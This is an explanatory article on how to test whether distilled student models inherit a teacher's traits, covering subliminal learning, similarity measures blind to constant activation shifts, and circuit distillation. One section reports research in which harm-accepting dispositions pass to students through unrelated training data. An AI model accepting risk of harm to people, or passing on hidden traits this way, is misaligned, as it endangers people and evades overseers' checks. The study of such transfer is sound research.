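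If someone rotated the finished student's activations by Q and adjusted its weights to keep its outputs the same, the activations would become h′Q. Subtracting the original model's activations would then mostly measure the rotation. The cosine with v_teacher would drop to roughly chance level, although the student's preference for cats would be unchanged. Nothing in a short training run on numbers tends to produce such a rotation, but longer training could gradually make the two models' coordinates diverge. A researcher can check for this by fitting the best rotation between the student's activations and the original model's. If leaving the activations unrotated fits almost as well, direct comparison is still valid.

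Shared coordinates also make rotation invariance unnecessary. If the student had its own random starting weights, one would first have to fit a rotation, as in the correspondence test, and then compare the aligned vectors.

### A constant shift is invisible to invariant measures

If a student inherits a trait as a fixed steering vector, most of the measures in earlier sections can't detect it at all. Suppose the student's activations equal those of the original model plus the same vector v on every evaluation input. In matrix form,

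Y = X + 1v^T,

where 1 is a column of n ones. This is a translation, so centring removes it and linear CKA is exactly 1. Distances between inputs don't change either, so Euclidean nearest-neighbour overlap is exactly 1 for every k. The result holds for a vector of any length and direction, and rotating the shifted activations doesn't change it. CCA and centred Procrustes distance are also blind to the shift.

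The shift can still change most of a network's answers. In the first bird example, the next unit has weights of 2 and 1 and gives the four birds values of 3, 4, 1 and 3. Suppose the network answers "red" when this value is above 4.5, so at first it answers "red" for none of them. Adding the vector (1, 0) to every bird's activations raises the values to 5, 6, 3 and 5. The network now answers "red" for three of the four birds, even though CKA and overlap between the old and new activations are both 1.

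The probe tests can miss the shift too. Harvey and colleagues note that translation doesn't affect the accuracy of a linear decoder with an intercept, so a new probe is equally accurate before and after the shift. A carried probe also misses the shift if the researcher centres the student's activations separately, as in step 1 of the procedure above. If the models share coordinates, the researcher can instead subtract the original model's mean from both sets of activations. The shift then adds w · v to every score from a probe with weights w.

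A trait such as a constant preference for cats doesn't distinguish one input from another, whereas a concept such as crest colour does, so a student can't acquire the concept through a constant shift in activations alone. To support a claim about a trait, researchers therefore need to compare average activations or behaviour rather than geometry.

### How constant real shifts are

The shift in a trained student varies with the input, so CKA and overlap are unlikely to be exactly 1 in practice. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3-VL-8B, a text-and-image model, and trained students on number sequences from teachers with various traits. The students' representations of unrelated images moved towards those of images of the trait. To isolate the constant part of this change, Amjith and colleagues averaged the students' shift over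 text tokens and added the result to every token in the original model. This moved the image representations 2.11 times as far as training had, partly because training had changed text tokens more than image tokens.

The effect can also depend on a few positions in the text. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) applied the learned updates only at the token "Qwen" and recovered most of the preference for cats or eagles. Applying them everywhere else removed the effect.

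Only variation in the shift across inputs affects CKA. If the shift on input i is v + e_i, centring removes v and leaves the differences among the e_i. Suppose a layer has 20 uncorrelated directions of equal variance, and half of the inputs move by half a standard deviation along one of them. If the choice of inputs is unrelated to their activations, CKA falls only to 0.997. The score also depends on which tokens the researcher compares. Activations from the same position in every prompt may show an almost constant shift, while a mixture of text and image tokens would show more variation, but the score would not identify the trait in either case.

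Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, dispute that steering vectors explain the standard case at all. They trained Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B students on numbers from two kinds of teacher, one given a system prompt and one given a steering vector. Both kinds of student acquired their teacher's preference. In students of steered teachers, the average change in activations closely matched the teacher's vector, with a sharp peak at the layer where the researchers had added it. Students of prompted teachers showed no such peak.

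The two papers compare students with different vectors, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Hadley and Gultepe obtained their vectors from requests to describe each animal, while Blank and colleagues used the system prompt's effect on number prompts. Hadley and Gultepe's second experiment is harder to reconcile. They froze the model and trained only a single steering vector on the numbers. This transferred the preference better than LoRA did when the data came from steered teachers, but failed when the data came from prompted teachers. They conclude that a prompt changes activations in every layer in ways that one vector may not reproduce.

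The two groups agree about steered teachers. For prompted teachers, the interventions by Blank and colleagues are good evidence that one direction matters in the models they tested, but it is still uncertain how much of the transfer that direction explains in other models.

### Agreement that predates distillation

A student's high similarity score after distillation may mostly reflect similarity that existed before training. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student learns to focus on the same sentences as its teacher when reading a chain of reasoning. The teacher was a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B, from a different family. Both read 128 of the teacher's solutions, and the researchers ranked the sentences by how much attention each model gave them from later parts of the text. They compared the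 two models' rankings and measured the overlap between their top five sentences, both before and after the student trained on such solutions.

| Measure of agreement | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | General knowledge, before | General knowledge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation over all sentences | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Jaccard similarity of the top five | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

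The rank correlation between student and teacher was 0.78 after distillation, but nine-tenths of it was there before, probably because some sentences are important to any competent language model. Without the earlier measurement, 0.78 would look like strong evidence that the student had inherited its teacher's way of ranking sentences. The top-five scores rose by 24 and 35 per cent in relative terms, but that is only about half a sentence more in common out of five.

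Hartman and colleagues interpret the increase as inheritance, but their comparison does not rule out that training on any reasoning of this kind might make a student attend to similar sentences. Comparing against a second student, trained on another teacher's solutions to the same problems, would show how much of the increase came from the first teacher.

### Students of opposite teachers

Tang and Yen (2026) include such comparison students in *Imprinting*. They trained two versions of the language model Qwen3-32B on 22 scenarios, making one more willing to accept a risk of human harm and the other less willing. These two teachers and the original model then answered the same science questions, none about safety. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version could answer correctly and trained separate students on each teacher's correct answers.

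They then tested the students on scenarios in which an AI agent can pursue its goal or avoid a stated risk to people. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each student avoided harm. The last two columns show the gap between the students after the further experiments described below.

| Student model | Harm-avoiding teacher (%) | Harm-accepting teacher (%) | Gap (points) | Gap, random tokens excluded | Gap, divergence tokens excluded |
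|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5 | 28.1 | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

The two students in each row started from the same model and trained on answers to the same questions, so the gap between them must come from differences between the teachers. Students of the original teacher fell between the two, which shows that both modified teachers had an effect.

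Tang and Yen also traced part of the effect to particular tokens. At about 2 per cent of positions, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens after the same text. Leaving these divergence tokens out of the training loss reduced the gap, but leaving out the same number of random tokens did not.

Unlike the preference for cats, this disposition passed between model families. Worked answers contain far more ordinary language than number sequences, which may give the student signals that have the same meaning in any model. Transfer was weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model, and one student model showed almost none. The experiment measured only behaviour, so it supports the claim that students got the disposition from their teachers but doesn't show whether both represent it in the same way.

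Comparing students of teachers with opposite traits can also show that a claim is too specific. Amjith and colleagues trained some students on numbers from a teacher prompted to love cats, and others on numbers from a teacher prompted to hate them. When asked which animal they love, the first group named a cat in 42 per cent of answers and the second in 39 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the original model. The similar rates in the two groups show that the students had mostly acquired cats as a topic, whereas comparing only the first group with the original model would have suggested that they had inherited a love of cats.

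The result depended on the trait. Students of the teacher that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite in 65 per cent of answers, compared with 3 per cent for students of the teacher that hated it. The result also varied between runs. When the three students whose teacher hated cats were asked which animal they hate, two almost never named cats, while the third did so in 60 per cent of its answers.

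Tests on a student's weights also need comparison students. Amjith and colleagues scored 12,688 English words by how strongly the learned update pushes activations towards each one. The student's own trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all 30. But some word ranks first even for a student with no trait, so the ranking alone can't show that a student has one. Comparing each word's score with its usual level in ten neutral students separated students with traits from those without almost perfectly.

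### Circuit distillation

A similarity score is more informative when it compares small parts that do the same job in two models. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) uses a circuit, a small set of components that together perform one task, in this case keeping track of which object is in which box. The components are attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from other tokens.

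Researchers matched heads between an eight-billion-parameter teacher and a smaller student by disabling one head at a time and measuring the effect on accuracy. They paired each student head with the teacher head whose removal gave the most similar accuracy. They then trained the student on the teacher's answers and, in one condition, also trained it to minimize 1 − CKA for each matched pair.

The table shows results for a one-billion-parameter student on new prompts. Causal importance is how much the answer changes when researchers replace a head's contribution with its value from a different prompt. The last column compares causal importance across matched heads.

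| Student | Mean CKA of matched heads | Attention to the correct object | Rank correlation of causal importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| After training on answers | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| After training on answers and CKA | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The rise in CKA to 0.71 is weak evidence on its own, since the student was trained to raise this score. The other two columns are stronger evidence because neither measure was part of the loss. They show that the matched heads came to behave more like the teacher's and to affect the answer in more similar ways.

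Three comparisons make the result more convincing. CKA between the same student heads and unmatched teacher heads stayed between 0.30 and 0.35, so the rise was specific to the matched pairs. The matched pairs had started at 0.37, barely above that range. When Wadhwa and colleagues paired the heads at random, the student's accuracy fell from 68 per cent before training to 58 per cent, while correct matching raised it to 77 per cent. Training on answers alone changed the heads only slightly, so most of the change came from the loss on internal activations.

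The matching is still approximate, because two heads can affect accuracy equally while performing different functions. The method also requires a known circuit in the teacher and a student that can already do the task to some extent. The student therefore gained a closer version of the teacher's mechanism, not an entirely new ability.

### Claims, tests and comparisons

| Claim | Test | Required comparison | What CKA or overlap adds |
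|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: the student encodes the concept | Train a linear probe on the student and test it on new inputs | Control labels, or groups missing from the probe's training data | A very high CKA guarantees a trace of concepts that dominate the teacher's activations; overlap at one k guarantees nothing about linear probes |
| Correspondence: the student encodes it as the teacher does | Fit a rotation without the concept's labels, then apply the teacher's probe without retraining | A new probe on the student, and carried probes for other concepts of similar variance | A CKA of 1 guarantees that every probe carries over on the evaluation inputs; lower scores show only how well the models match overall |
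| Use: the student relies on it | Remove or add the concept's direction and measure behaviour | A random direction of the same size, and behaviours that should not change | Nothing about the particular concept |
| Origin: the student has it because of this teacher | Repeat the other tests on comparison students | The same student before distillation, and a student of a matched teacher without the concept | A higher score than both comparison students suggests that this teacher had some influence, but not on which concept; a constant shift leaves no trace in either score |
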